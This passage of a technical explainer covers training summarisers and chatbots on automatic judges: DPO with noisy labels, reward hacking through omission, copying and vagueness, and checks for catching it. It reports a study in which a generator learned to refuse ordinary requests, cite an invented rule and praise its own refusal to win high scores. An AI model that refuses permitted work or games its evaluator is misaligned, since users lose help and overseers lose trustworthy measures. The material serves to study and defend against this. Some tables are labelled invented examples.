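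Even so, the judge rated the full method's summaries higher. When users asked for a balanced summary, LLaMA's average completeness rose from 0.70 to 0.75 and its conciseness from 0.69 to 0.85. Its faithfulness stayed at 0.82 and Qwen's at 0.85, while Mistral's fell from 0.90 to 0.81. Mistral's drop is uncertain because it did not appear in a second judge's scores. But the results give no evidence that ranking summaries on other qualities makes them more faithful.

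### Why outputs can improve while the order stays poor

Zablotskaia and colleagues found the same pattern with faithfulness. At their strongest setting, the rank correlation between log-probability and entailment score rose from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still modest for a method that raised the judge's score by up to 31 points. They pooled summaries of different documents, so the correlation among summaries of the same document could be higher or lower.

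One reason is that a reader sees only one output. Beam search returns a text near the top of the generator's distribution, so the order of the other candidates doesn't affect the output.

Differences in wording also affect log-probability far more than differences in faithfulness do. Suppose training raises the probability of the correct digit in the flood-wall story from 0.30 to 0.85. The generator now gets the vote right far more often, yet the log-probability of candidate B has risen by only 1.04. The log-probabilities of two differently worded summaries can easily differ by 20, so an increase of 1 would almost never change their order. Near-identical pairs such as B and C are therefore a much better test of whether the generator has learned to assign higher probability to faithful summaries.

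DPO's loss can also fall while a pair stays in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* proves that a pair is in the right order only once its loss has fallen to −log σ(−βg₀). For B and C, with g₀ = −0.51 and β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.668, just below the starting loss of 0.693. For a pair with g₀ = −20 and the same β, the threshold is 0.127, which ordinary training may never reach.

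The paper's experiments match this. By the time its validation loss was lowest, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on human preferences had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. DPO had mostly widened the gap in pairs that were already in the right order. Publicly available models trained on preferences ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on most datasets. One of them, Zephyr-7B-DPO, ranked 42% correctly by total probability and 54% by average probability per token, although perfect training would typically have reached 98% or 99%.

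Ranking accuracy can also improve while new outputs get worse. Early in training, ranking accuracy and the quality of new outputs rose together. Once the model had moved far from its starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising, but a GPT-4 judge chose the model's outputs less often. Better ranking of old candidates therefore doesn't justify more training if new outputs are getting worse.

### What wrong labels do to training

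The effect of a wrong label depends on whether the judge's errors are random. Let p be the probability that a careful reader prefers the first of two candidates, and let ε be the probability that the judge flips the label. The training data then favour the first candidate with probability

q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε

If p = 0.90 and the judge flips 30% of labels, q = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66. The average DPO loss over many such pairs is −q log σ(h) − (1 − q) log σ(−h). It is smallest when σ(h) = q, so the best margin is

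h = log [q / (1 − q)]

This is 2.20 with clean labels and 0.66 with 30% flips. The generator learns a weaker preference, but in the right direction. Rearranging the formula for q shows why:

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, q stays on the same side of one half as p.

With the margin loss, by contrast, random flips weaken the push on the gap g by 60% but leave its target at δ. The average loss is q max(0, δ − g) + (1 − q) max(0, δ + g). Between −δ and δ, this changes by 1 − 2q for each unit of g, which is −0.80 with clean labels and −0.32 with noisy ones. Both are negative, so training increases the gap until it reaches δ. Beyond δ, the average loss rises.

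| Judge's flip rate | Share of labels for the better candidate | Best DPO margin | Best gap under the margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | δ |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | δ |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | δ |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | δ |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 | −δ |

Nishimori and colleagues prove a more general version for symmetric losses, meaning any loss ℓ for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is the same for every z. Such a loss ranks models in the same order with noisy labels as with clean ones if the error rates are below one half. The margin loss has this property only between −δ and δ, where the two terms add up to 2δ, and the DPO loss does not have it at all.

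These results hold on average over many similar pairs. A large generator that sees each pair several times can also memorise individual wrong labels, which is a reason to keep training short.

Systematic errors are much more damaging than random ones. Suppose the judge still flips 30% of labels overall, but its mistakes are concentrated in pairs where the unfaithful summary copies most of its words from the source. These pairs make up 20% of the data, and the judge gets 80% of them wrong. It flips only 17.5% of the rest. For the copied pairs, q is 0.26 and the best DPO margin is −1.05, so the generator learns to prefer the unfaithful summary. For the rest, the best margin is 1.15. The judge's overall accuracy is the same as with random noise, and more data from the same judge would only make the generator more certain to learn the wrong preference on the copied pairs.

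### Losses designed for noisy labels

Several variants of DPO try to reduce the harm from wrong labels. The simplest, conservative DPO (cDPO), mixes the loss for the given label with the loss for the reversed one:

L = (1 − ε) L(y⁺ over y⁻) + ε L(y⁻ over y⁺)

This stops the generator from becoming too confident in any label, but it doesn't recover the true preference. In the example with 30% flips, it lowers the best margin further, from 0.66 to 0.26. Robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the reversed loss instead, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains:

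L = [(1 − ε) L(y⁺ over y⁻) − ε L(y⁻ over y⁺)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average this restores the clean margin of 2.20. It also increases random variation, because at ε = 0.3 the two losses have weights of 1.75 and −0.75. At ε = 0.5 the formula is undefined. The developer also has to know the flip rate. The names are easy to confuse, since *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives the cDPO formula under the name rDPO. The method that paper proposes sets a different target margin for each pair.

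Other methods try to identify which labels are wrong. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weight for each pair. It also describes ROPO, which alternates between noise-tolerant training and removing suspicious pairs. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) treat each label as correct, flipped or effectively a tie. They start with ordinary DPO, then compare the generator's margin on each pair with its recent average. A high margin supports the label, a strongly negative one suggests a flip, and one near the average suggests a tie. Training then reinforces the label, reverses it or discourages a large margin, in proportion to the evidence.

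To test the method, Cho and colleagues reversed some labels and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred this model's answers to those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels.

| Method | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-PO | 51.9% | 48.8% | 43.8% | 31.3% |
| Dr.DPO | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
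| RE-PO | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| ROPO | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |

ROPO and PLC-DPO clearly handled heavy noise best. The difference between them is less certain, because the test has only 80 questions and each figure has a margin of error of about 11 points. That margin could also explain why both scored higher with 20% of labels flipped than with 5%. The comparison also includes a method called rDPO, but the paper credits it to different researchers from those who proposed the noise correction, so its results may not describe the formula above.

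All of these tests concern general chat quality and random flips, but a faithfulness judge's errors are often systematic. A method such as PLC-DPO could make such errors worse because it uses the generator's own margin to assess the label. If the generator has trouble learning that B is better than C, the method may treat the correct label as a mistake. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margin may be unreliable when the generator and its frozen copy share systematic errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate depend on the individual pair, which is a better starting point for judges.

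A developer who has labelled a validation sample can do something similar without a new algorithm. For example, the invented results for 400 pairs, given earlier, provide an estimate of q for each size of score gap, with a human tie counted as half a preference for each side. The developer then trains with the DPO loss −q log σ(h) − (1 − q) log σ(−h), using the q estimated for each pair's score gap instead of a hard label.

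| Judge's score gap | Estimated q | Best DPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.21 |
| Over 0.50 | 0.90 | 2.20 |

These soft labels give DPO a finite target and keep as much of the judge's score as the human labels support. They correct only for noise that the score gap predicts. If the judge wrongly prefers copied text by a large score gap, those pairs still get a q of 0.90. The developer should therefore also estimate q separately for pairs that differ in copying or length, and drop any group where q is below one half.

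## How training exploits the judge, and how to detect it

A judge that agrees well with people during validation can still mislead the generator during training. Validation uses a sample of the generator's ordinary outputs, but training favours the outputs with the highest scores. An output can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and training selects for both. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score keeps rising while the outputs get worse for readers. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once it is used as a target. They add that strong training pushes a generator towards unusual outputs that were rare in the judge's own training data.

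### Choosing the best of 16

Suppose a judge's score s is the sum of a candidate's true quality q and an error e, where q and e are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. This judge orders 75% of random pairs correctly, so it could easily pass validation.

The score has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scored of 16 candidates beats the average score by

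1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5

Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so true quality accounts for only 1.25 of this gain and error accounts for the other 1.25.

| Candidates to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |

Random errors make the result disappointing but not harmful. The generator cannot learn to reproduce them because they are not tied to anything in the text. If training raises the generator's average quality to that of the chosen candidates, both the quality and the scores of its new outputs will rise by 1.25, because each new output gets a new random error.

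### An error the generator can repeat

The outcome changes if the error depends on something the generator controls, such as length. Suppose the judge overrates short summaries, so that its score is q + d, where d is how many standard deviations shorter a summary is than the original average. Readers barely notice small differences in length but lose more and more information as summaries shrink, so the value to them is q − 0.2d².

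In each round, the judge picks the best of 16 candidate summaries for each document. Training then moves the generator's average q and d to the averages of the chosen summaries, while the spread of the candidates stays the same.

| Rounds of training | Judge's score | Value to readers | Pairs of new outputs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 75% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 61% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 1.25 | 51% |
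| 3 | 7.5 | 0.94 | 44% |
| 4 | 10.0 | 0.00 | 40% |

After four rounds, the judge's score has risen by 10, but the summaries are no more valuable than at the start. The judge still applies the same rule, but the generator now writes summaries for which that rule is wrong. Before training, this judge and the one with random errors both order 75% of pairs correctly, so overall accuracy does not distinguish them, but breaking the validation results down by length could.

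### What a faithfulness score rewards by mistake

Flood-wall candidate A, "The council approved a flood wall", shows how an uninformative output wins. Suppose the generator gets the vote right 85% of the time when it includes it. With the entailment judge's scores from earlier, a detailed summary then averages

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.62 = 0.90

while A always scores 0.98. Even a generator that never made a mistake would score only 0.95 with the details. The claim-splitting judge gives the detailed version an average of 0.95 and A a perfect 1.00, so including the details can never pay off. A generator trained on either judge has a reason to leave out whatever it might get wrong.

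Leaving things out is one of several ways to raise the score without becoming better at summarising:

| Form | Flood-wall example | Why the score rises |
|---|---|---|
| Saying less | "The council approved a flood wall." | Fewer statements can be wrong |
| Dropping risky details | "The council approved a £2m flood wall." | The vote count was the likeliest error |
| Vagueness | "A majority of the council approved a flood wall." | A broad statement is harder to get wrong |
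| Copying | The source's sentence about the vote, word for word | The source always supports its own words |
| Repetition | "The council approved a flood wall. Councillors backed the wall." | Repeated claims count as supported claims |

All of these summaries are faithful. The judge may be right about every one of them and still be a poor guide, because faithfulness is only part of what readers want.

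How a summariser exploits the judge depends on the judge. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning to train the same kind of summariser on two different rewards. With entailment judges, summaries of XSum articles quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Summaries of Reddit posts, trained with judges of overall summary quality, doubled in length, as did the longest passage they copied. However, the entailment ranking in SLiC-NLI made summaries longer and more repetitive, so entailment does not always favour short text.

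Early work found both copying and repetition in trained summarisers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), summarisers trained by reinforcement learning copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. The starting model copied only sometimes, but it was accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) found redundant sentences in 6 of 20 summaries from a model trained on ROUGE-L, a reward based on word overlap, compared with 2 of 20 from a model trained on a learned reward.

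Some judges also give higher scores for text that adds no information about the source. Ramprasad and Wallace added stock phrases to summaries, such as a statement that the summary follows from the document. This raised the scores of SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by 0.10 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting a real error. In one hand-picked example, AlignScore's score for a claim about a games console rose from 0.33 to 0.76. GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed.

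### An entailment reward tested by people

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, studied what a generator gains and loses when it trains directly on an entailment score. The generator and judge each had 11 billion parameters. The generator first learned to summarise XSum articles by imitation. They then used reinforcement learning to maximise the judge's log-probability that the article supports the generator's summary, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. They trained one version with a weak penalty (a weight of 0.1) and another with a stronger penalty (0.2) and a lower sampling temperature. Three people answered yes-or-no questions about each system's summaries of 100 articles.

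| | Imitation only | Strong anchor | Weak anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: supported | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| People: supported | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| People: covers what matters | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| People: concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Words that also appear in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

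The improvement is real and large. With the weak anchor, the share of summaries that people accepted more than doubled, rising by almost as many points as the judge's figure. Using the same judge only to remove unsupported references from the imitation data raised the share people accepted to just 31.3%.

However, the judge was a poor guide to how many errors remained. If it accepted every summary that people accepted, it would have wrongly accepted about 37% of all summaries before training (63.9 − 27.3) and 38% after (94.7 − 56.6). Training would have removed nearly all the errors the judge could detect and hardly any of the others. The judge's false-acceptance rate (the share of unfaithful summaries that it accepts) would have risen from 50% to 88%, even if the generator hadn't learned any new way to fool the judge.

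The remaining errors fit this explanation. A majority of raters found unsupported material in 39 of the weak-anchor summaries, and in 28 of these it was a small addition, such as a name, number or job title. The judge had accepted most of them. One summary correctly described a man as the Irish ambassador, but the article did not mention this. Roit and colleagues suspect that the judge relied on its own knowledge in such cases, which would mean that it rewarded factuality instead of faithfulness.

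To see how the generator raised its score, they examined 60 cases in which the judge's verdict on a summary changed between two stages of strong-anchor training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 cases the newer summary left out a detail, such as a place, time or cause. In 13 it replaced something specific with something broader, so that astronauts who had "landed in Florida" had now "returned to Earth". In 16 it changed the main claim, and in 8 it swapped one detail for another. (Some cases involved more than one change.)

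So the generator became more faithful partly by including less information. The raters apparently did not mind, since they also judged the new summaries more concise and better at covering what matters. But leaving out a detail is an improvement only if the detail was wrong, and nobody asked the raters how many correct details were missing. XSum's one-sentence summaries also leave little room for omissions.

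With the strong-anchor settings, summaries from the smallest generator tested, which had 220 million parameters, shrank to about half the length of the references, while those from the larger models changed only slightly. The anchor therefore may not prevent this shortening in small generators.

### Rewarding completeness as well

Scoring completeness alongside faithfulness removes A's advantage. If B covers all three key facts and A covers one, their completeness scores are 1.00 and 0.33. Averaging these with the entailment scores gives B 0.98 and A 0.66.

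*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) tested how much such feedback helps. Its dataset, FeedSum, contains 125,000 document-summary pairs from seven domains, with summaries written by 13 models of varying quality. Language models scored the summaries in four ways. The two simplest used one overall score from 1 to 5, given by Llama-3-8B in the first and Llama-3-70B in the second. In the third, the 70B model gave separate scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. In the fourth, it checked each sentence for errors and each key fact for coverage, which produced three percentages.

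For each set of scores, Song and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 92,000 pairs. People then checked 70 summaries from each system. The second column below shows how well each type of feedback correlated with human scores on a separate dataset.

| Feedback used for training | Correlation with people | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (8B) | – | 0.902 | 0.636 | 0.784 |
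| 8B judge, one score | 0.358 | 0.868 | 0.669 | 0.826 |
| 70B judge, one score | 0.470 | 0.947 | 0.675 | 0.840 |
| 70B judge, three scores | 0.589 | 0.925 | 0.664 | 0.869 |
| 70B judge, sentences and key facts | 0.649 | 0.980 | 0.697 | 0.959 |
| None (70B) | – | 0.953 | 0.659 | 0.792 |

Feedback from the weak judge made the summaries less faithful, and an automatic evaluation of 1,400 documents showed a similar drop, from 0.864 to 0.836. Using three scores instead of one did not help by itself. The largest improvement came from checking individual sentences and key facts.

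The pairs help explain why. When summaries were ranked by three coarse scores, 95% of the preferred ones came from large language models, and 81% of the rejected ones came from older models such as BART. A generator could match most of that ranking by writing in the style of a large language model, which Llama-3-8B already did. When summaries were ranked by the detailed checks, 69% of the rejected ones came from large language models, so style was a much weaker clue to which summary was preferred.

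The best 8B model scored higher than the untrained 70B model on all three qualities. Its lead in conciseness is convincing, but its lead in faithfulness is small for a sample of 70 summaries. The two models tied at 0.931 in the automatic evaluation, which used the same kind of judge that had labelled the training pairs, although Song and colleagues report similar trends with GPT-4o.

They also trained on one quality at a time. These are the changes from the untrained 8B model in the automatic evaluation:

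| Trained on | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness only | +0.078 | −0.006 | +0.236 |
| Completeness only | −0.018 | +0.057 | −0.012 |
| Conciseness only | +0.013 | −0.090 | +0.442 |
| Average of all three | +0.067 | +0.031 | +0.209 |

Training on faithfulness alone can make summaries lose information, but doesn't always; here it barely reduced completeness. Training on all three scores instead lowered faithfulness by about one point and raised completeness by nearly four, which is a good trade-off for most summarisers.

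However, averaging can allow a summary with errors to be preferred. Song and colleagues allowed a summary to be preferred if its average score was at least 80%. A complete and concise summary with an error in one of its four sentences would average 92% and qualify. A developer who cares most about faithfulness should first require the preferred summary to be free of detected errors, then rank by completeness.

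### Generators that fool language-model judges

Large language models are less easily fooled by stock phrases than small classifiers are, but training can still exploit their weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train generators on general instructions. Their standard of quality was gpt-oss-120b, a large reasoning model. It labelled the data used to train smaller judges, which supplied the rewards, and it evaluated the resulting generators.

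When the judge gave a score without reasoning first, most generators eventually reached its maximum score of 9 while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

With judges that reasoned before scoring, the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose too. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that one generator, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule against them, and praise its own refusal. All 100 outputs they inspected followed this strategy. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training: on a creative-writing benchmark judged by that model, the generator beat the baseline about 90% of the time. Even with instructions rewritten to describe the strategy, gpt-oss-120b still gave it high scores.

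Validation would not have predicted this exploitation. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning but had detailed marking criteria agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly more closely than the best reasoning judge did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.897 against 0.893), yet generators trained on it soon exploited its errors.

Less exotic failures are probably more relevant to summarisation. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics problems, using judges that saw each model's solution but not the correct answer. In one setting with a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The judge's false-acceptance rate rose from 27% to 86%. The accepted answers were often fluent solutions with one mistake, such as a wrong final sum, like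 flood-wall candidate C.

Wang also trained the same generator on the correct answers, and it still did not improve measurably, so the lack of progress cannot be attributed to the judge. A larger generator improved by 5.4 percentage points when trained on the correct answers but showed no detectable gain with any of the judges. Across 12 combinations of judge and generator, more accurate judges ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, so a better judge reduces the problem, even if it does not remove it.

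These experiments used reinforcement learning, which searches for high scores throughout training. Training once on a fixed set of pairs gives the generator fewer chances to learn such tricks, because the judge never scores its new outputs. That protection weakens if the developer repeatedly generates and ranks new candidates.

### Why more judges help only partly

Averaging several judges reduces random errors. In the best-of-16 example, averaging five judges with independent errors would raise the gain in true quality from 1.25 to 1.61. But if all five overrate short summaries by the same amount, the gain stays at 1.25 and the summaries get shorter just as quickly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the general result that training on an average of judges with a shared bias produces a generator that fits that bias.

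Eisenstein and colleagues found that groups of five judges gave better results than single judges, especially if the five had been pretrained separately. But the entailment judges all gave higher scores to shorter summaries with fewer numbers, so averaging their scores did not stop the summaries from getting shorter.

### Finding the likely weakness before training

A developer can estimate which weakness training will exploit first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answers to mathematics problems. They defined each kind's exposure as how often the starting generator produced it multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs in which the generator exploited the judge, the first kind it exploited had the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone identified that kind in only 6 of the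 12.

The same calculation suggests why faithfulness training so often leads to omission. Suppose 20% of a generator's candidates leave out an important figure, and the judge ranks half of these above an equally faithful candidate that includes it. The exposure is 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10. If one candidate in 1,000 contains an empty stock phrase and the judge overrates 90% of those, the exposure is only 0.0009. Although the judge is more likely to overrate the stock phrase, training will reinforce omission first because the generator already produces it much more often.

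This remains an extrapolation. Lyu and colleagues did not test summaries, and they had to add the meaningless answers to the generator's training data because it almost never produced them on its own. Their method also predicts only the first weakness. In some runs, the generator later shifted to a kind of answer that the judge accepted more readily, so the developer should repeat the audit during training.

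### Checking the trained generator

The first check is a held-out judge of a different kind. If an entailment classifier supplied the training scores, the held-out judge could be a large language model from another family that checks claims one by one. A bigger version of the training judge is a poor choice. When Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their generators with a larger judge trained on the same data, it showed less reward hacking than an unrelated language model did. Agreement between the two judges is also a useful signal and needs no human labels. In the same experiments, the correlation between different judges' rankings of new summaries fell as training went on. However, this signal will not reveal a weakness that the judges share, because they will agree.

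People therefore need to read some outputs. About 200 documents, each with one summary from the old generator and one from the new, are enough to detect a drop in unfaithful summaries from 30% to 20%, since the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points. Readers should not know which system wrote which summary. They should mark every unsupported statement, so that the developer can report errors per claim as well as per summary. They should also note missing important facts, because Adams and colleagues found in chemistry abstracts that fewer errors can come with lower relevance.

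The developer should measure completeness, copying and length separately on a larger sample. For completeness, the developer should list the source's key facts before anyone sees the summaries. For copying, the developer can calculate density and the share of summary words that appear in the source.

An improvement in faithfulness means more if the new generator copies no more than the old one. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) devised a way to separate gains in faithfulness from increases in copying. They divided a set of news headlines into four groups by how much each headline copied from its article, and trained an ordinary BART model on each group. People judged 72% of outputs faithful for the model trained on the headlines that copied least and 89% for the model trained on those that copied most, although none of the four models was specially trained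 to be faithful. The results for these models form a control curve. The last column below uses straight lines between the four results to estimate how faithful an ordinary model would be with the same amount of copying.

| System | Words found in the source | Faithful, according to people | Expected from copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART trained on all headlines | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
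| Training only on words that DAE accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selecting the least copied output that a judge accepts | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

The second and third systems beat ordinary BART by three or four points, but copying alone could explain the gain. Only the last system was more faithful than expected from how much it copied. A developer without the budget for four extra models can make a rougher comparison by selecting summaries from the old generator that copy about as much as the new ones.

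The developer should then measure the judge's agreement with people again, on pairs written by the trained generator. The original validation result no longer applies, as the rise in false acceptances in Wang's experiment shows. If agreement has fallen well below the original level, the developer should not use the judge to rank another round of candidates. Ties also become more common as the generator improves, and asking the judge to compare answers directly can reduce them. In a test by Landesberg on 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers, asking GPT-5 to compare two answers instead of scoring each one reduced ties from 60% to 4%. With direct comparison, the judge achieved 61% of the possible improvement over random choice, up from 21%.

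Finally, the developer needs a rule for stopping, written down before training begins. One reasonable rule is to test a saved copy of the generator at regular intervals and stop at the first of these events:

- The held-out judge's score has not improved for two tests in a row.
- Completeness has fallen by more than 0.03 from its starting level.
- The share of copied words has risen by more than 5 percentage points.
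- Average length has changed by more than 10%.

The developer then returns to the last copy that met all the limits. These invented results show how the rule works:

| Test | Training judge | Held-out judge | Completeness | Copied words | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 70% | 58 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 71% | 57 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 73% | 54 |
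| 3 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 77% | 47 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 82% | 39 |

Training should stop at the third test, and the developer should keep the copy of the model from the second. At the third test, the summaries are still improving by both judges' measures, but they have lost 13% of the key facts they covered at the start and are 19% shorter. Without the last three limits, training would have continued past the fourth test.

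Picking the best of several saved copies of the generator by the held-out judge's score also selects for that judge's errors, so its score for the chosen copy will be slightly too high. The human evaluation should therefore use documents that played no part in the choice.

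## Answers checked against retrieved evidence

An automatic judge checks a summary by comparing it with the source. A chatbot's answer to a question often has no source, so the judge has to find evidence itself. It splits the answer into claims, searches for documents about each one and checks whether they support it. The score depends on the search as well as the answer, so a failed search can cause the judge to rank the wrong answer first.

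The judge may also be measuring factuality rather than faithfulness. If the developer retrieves passages and gives them to the generator, those passages are the source, and the judge can check faithfulness to them. If the generator answers from memory, the judge is estimating factuality, as far as its search allows. Factuality seems harder to judge. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies from retrieved passages. The judge's agreement with human raters (weighted kappa) was 0.40 on whether the passages supported an answer, but only 0.14 on whether the answer was correct.

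### How search errors enter the ranking

Suppose one answer makes 20 claims about a famous battle, 18 of them true, and another makes 20 claims about a nearby village, 19 of them true. The search finds evidence for 95% of the true claims about the battle but only 80% of those about the village. On average, the judge will count 17.1 supported claims in the battle answer and 15.2 in the village answer, so it will rank the less accurate answer higher. Because this error is systematic, a generator trained on many such pairs would learn to prefer facts that are easy to look up.

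A claim without evidence may be false, or it may be true but poorly documented. The usual score, supported claims divided by all claims, counts it as an error either way. Leaving such claims out of the score would avoid penalizing true claims about obscure facts, but the generator could then gain by making claims that nobody can check.

Separating false claims from undocumented ones is also difficult. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles that language models write from memory, had human experts review 99 claims that its judge had divided equally into supported, refuted and lacking evidence. The experts labelled 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 lacking evidence. They disagreed with the judge most often about refuted claims, where the question was whether the evidence contradicted the claim or just didn't mention it. Such disagreements largely cancel out in the totals, as *LLMpedia*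 points out, but a single wrong verdict can decide the winner of a preference pair.

### Nine of ten claims against eighteen of twenty-two

Even with perfect verdicts, the developer has to decide what makes one answer better than another. Take a short answer and a long answer to the same question:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 9 of 10 | 18 of 22 |
| Precision (share supported) | 0.90 | 0.82 |
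| Number of supported claims | 9 | 18 |
| Number of unsupported claims | 1 | 4 |

The long answer contains twice as many supported facts as the short one but four times as many unsupported claims, so its precision is lower. Ranking by precision alone trains the generator to write less, as it did with summaries.

Precision is also sensitive to single search errors when an answer has few claims. If the search misses the evidence for one of the short answer's nine supported claims, its precision falls to 0.80 and the long answer ranks higher. If the search has an independent 10% chance of missing the evidence for each supported claim in both answers, the precision ranking is reversed about 24% of the time.

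### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues, whose rule for selecting pairs of similar length appeared earlier, built a reward that takes all of this into account. With F for the number of supported claims and T for the total, it is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail, with each extra fact worth less than the one before. W, the relevance term, is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and relevance.

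Adding 1 to the total also discourages very short answers. One correct claim on its own scores 0.50, while ten correct claims score 0.91. For the short and long answers above, with W equal, the weight on detail decides the winner:

| Weight on detail (λ) | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.818 | 0.783 |
| 0.01 | 0.841 | 0.812 |
| 0.1 | 1.048 | 1.077 |

The order changes when λ is about 0.055. Chen and colleagues set μ to 0.1, so winning the relevance comparison counts for nearly three times as much as the difference in precision between these two answers.

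They added the relevance term because a generator can be precise and detailed without answering the question. When they asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it wrote that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen and colleagues first trained the generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to reason before answering by having it imitate the most precise of ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions. They then trained one version with DPO on length-matched pairs and others with reinforcement learning, which compared four new answers to each question and reinforced those with above-average rewards. VeriScore, the claim-checking tool they used, originally took about two minutes to check an answer. They cut this to under five seconds by running the searches and checks in parallel. Checking the roughly 16,000 answers in a training run one after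 another would then take less than a day instead of 22 days.

The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
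| Reinforcement learning: precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision also had the lowest win rate. It raised both precision and detail by adding true statements of little relevance, so a developer who looked only at the claim counts would have picked the worst model for users. Chen and colleagues chose as their main model the version trained on precision and relevance, with no separate reward for detail.

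Matching the lengths of the DPO pairs kept the answers detailed but did not keep them helpful. Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning avoids this loss of quality, but the comparison favours it because they selected the DPO pairs by precision without considering relevance. Reinforcement learning on precision alone also had a win rate below 50%. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate by 10.9 points, most of the 16.6-point difference between DPO and the main model. DPO might have done much better if the pairs had also been selected for relevance.

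Nobody checked the results by hand. Chen and colleagues cite an estimated cost of $4 per answer for human verification. They used different language models to check claims in training and in the final evaluation, but both checks relied on Google Search, so a fact that the search cannot find would count as an error in both. The gain in precision is large enough that some of it is probably real, but 68.1% is not a reliable estimate of the share of claims that are true.

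### When the preferred answer is the less factual one

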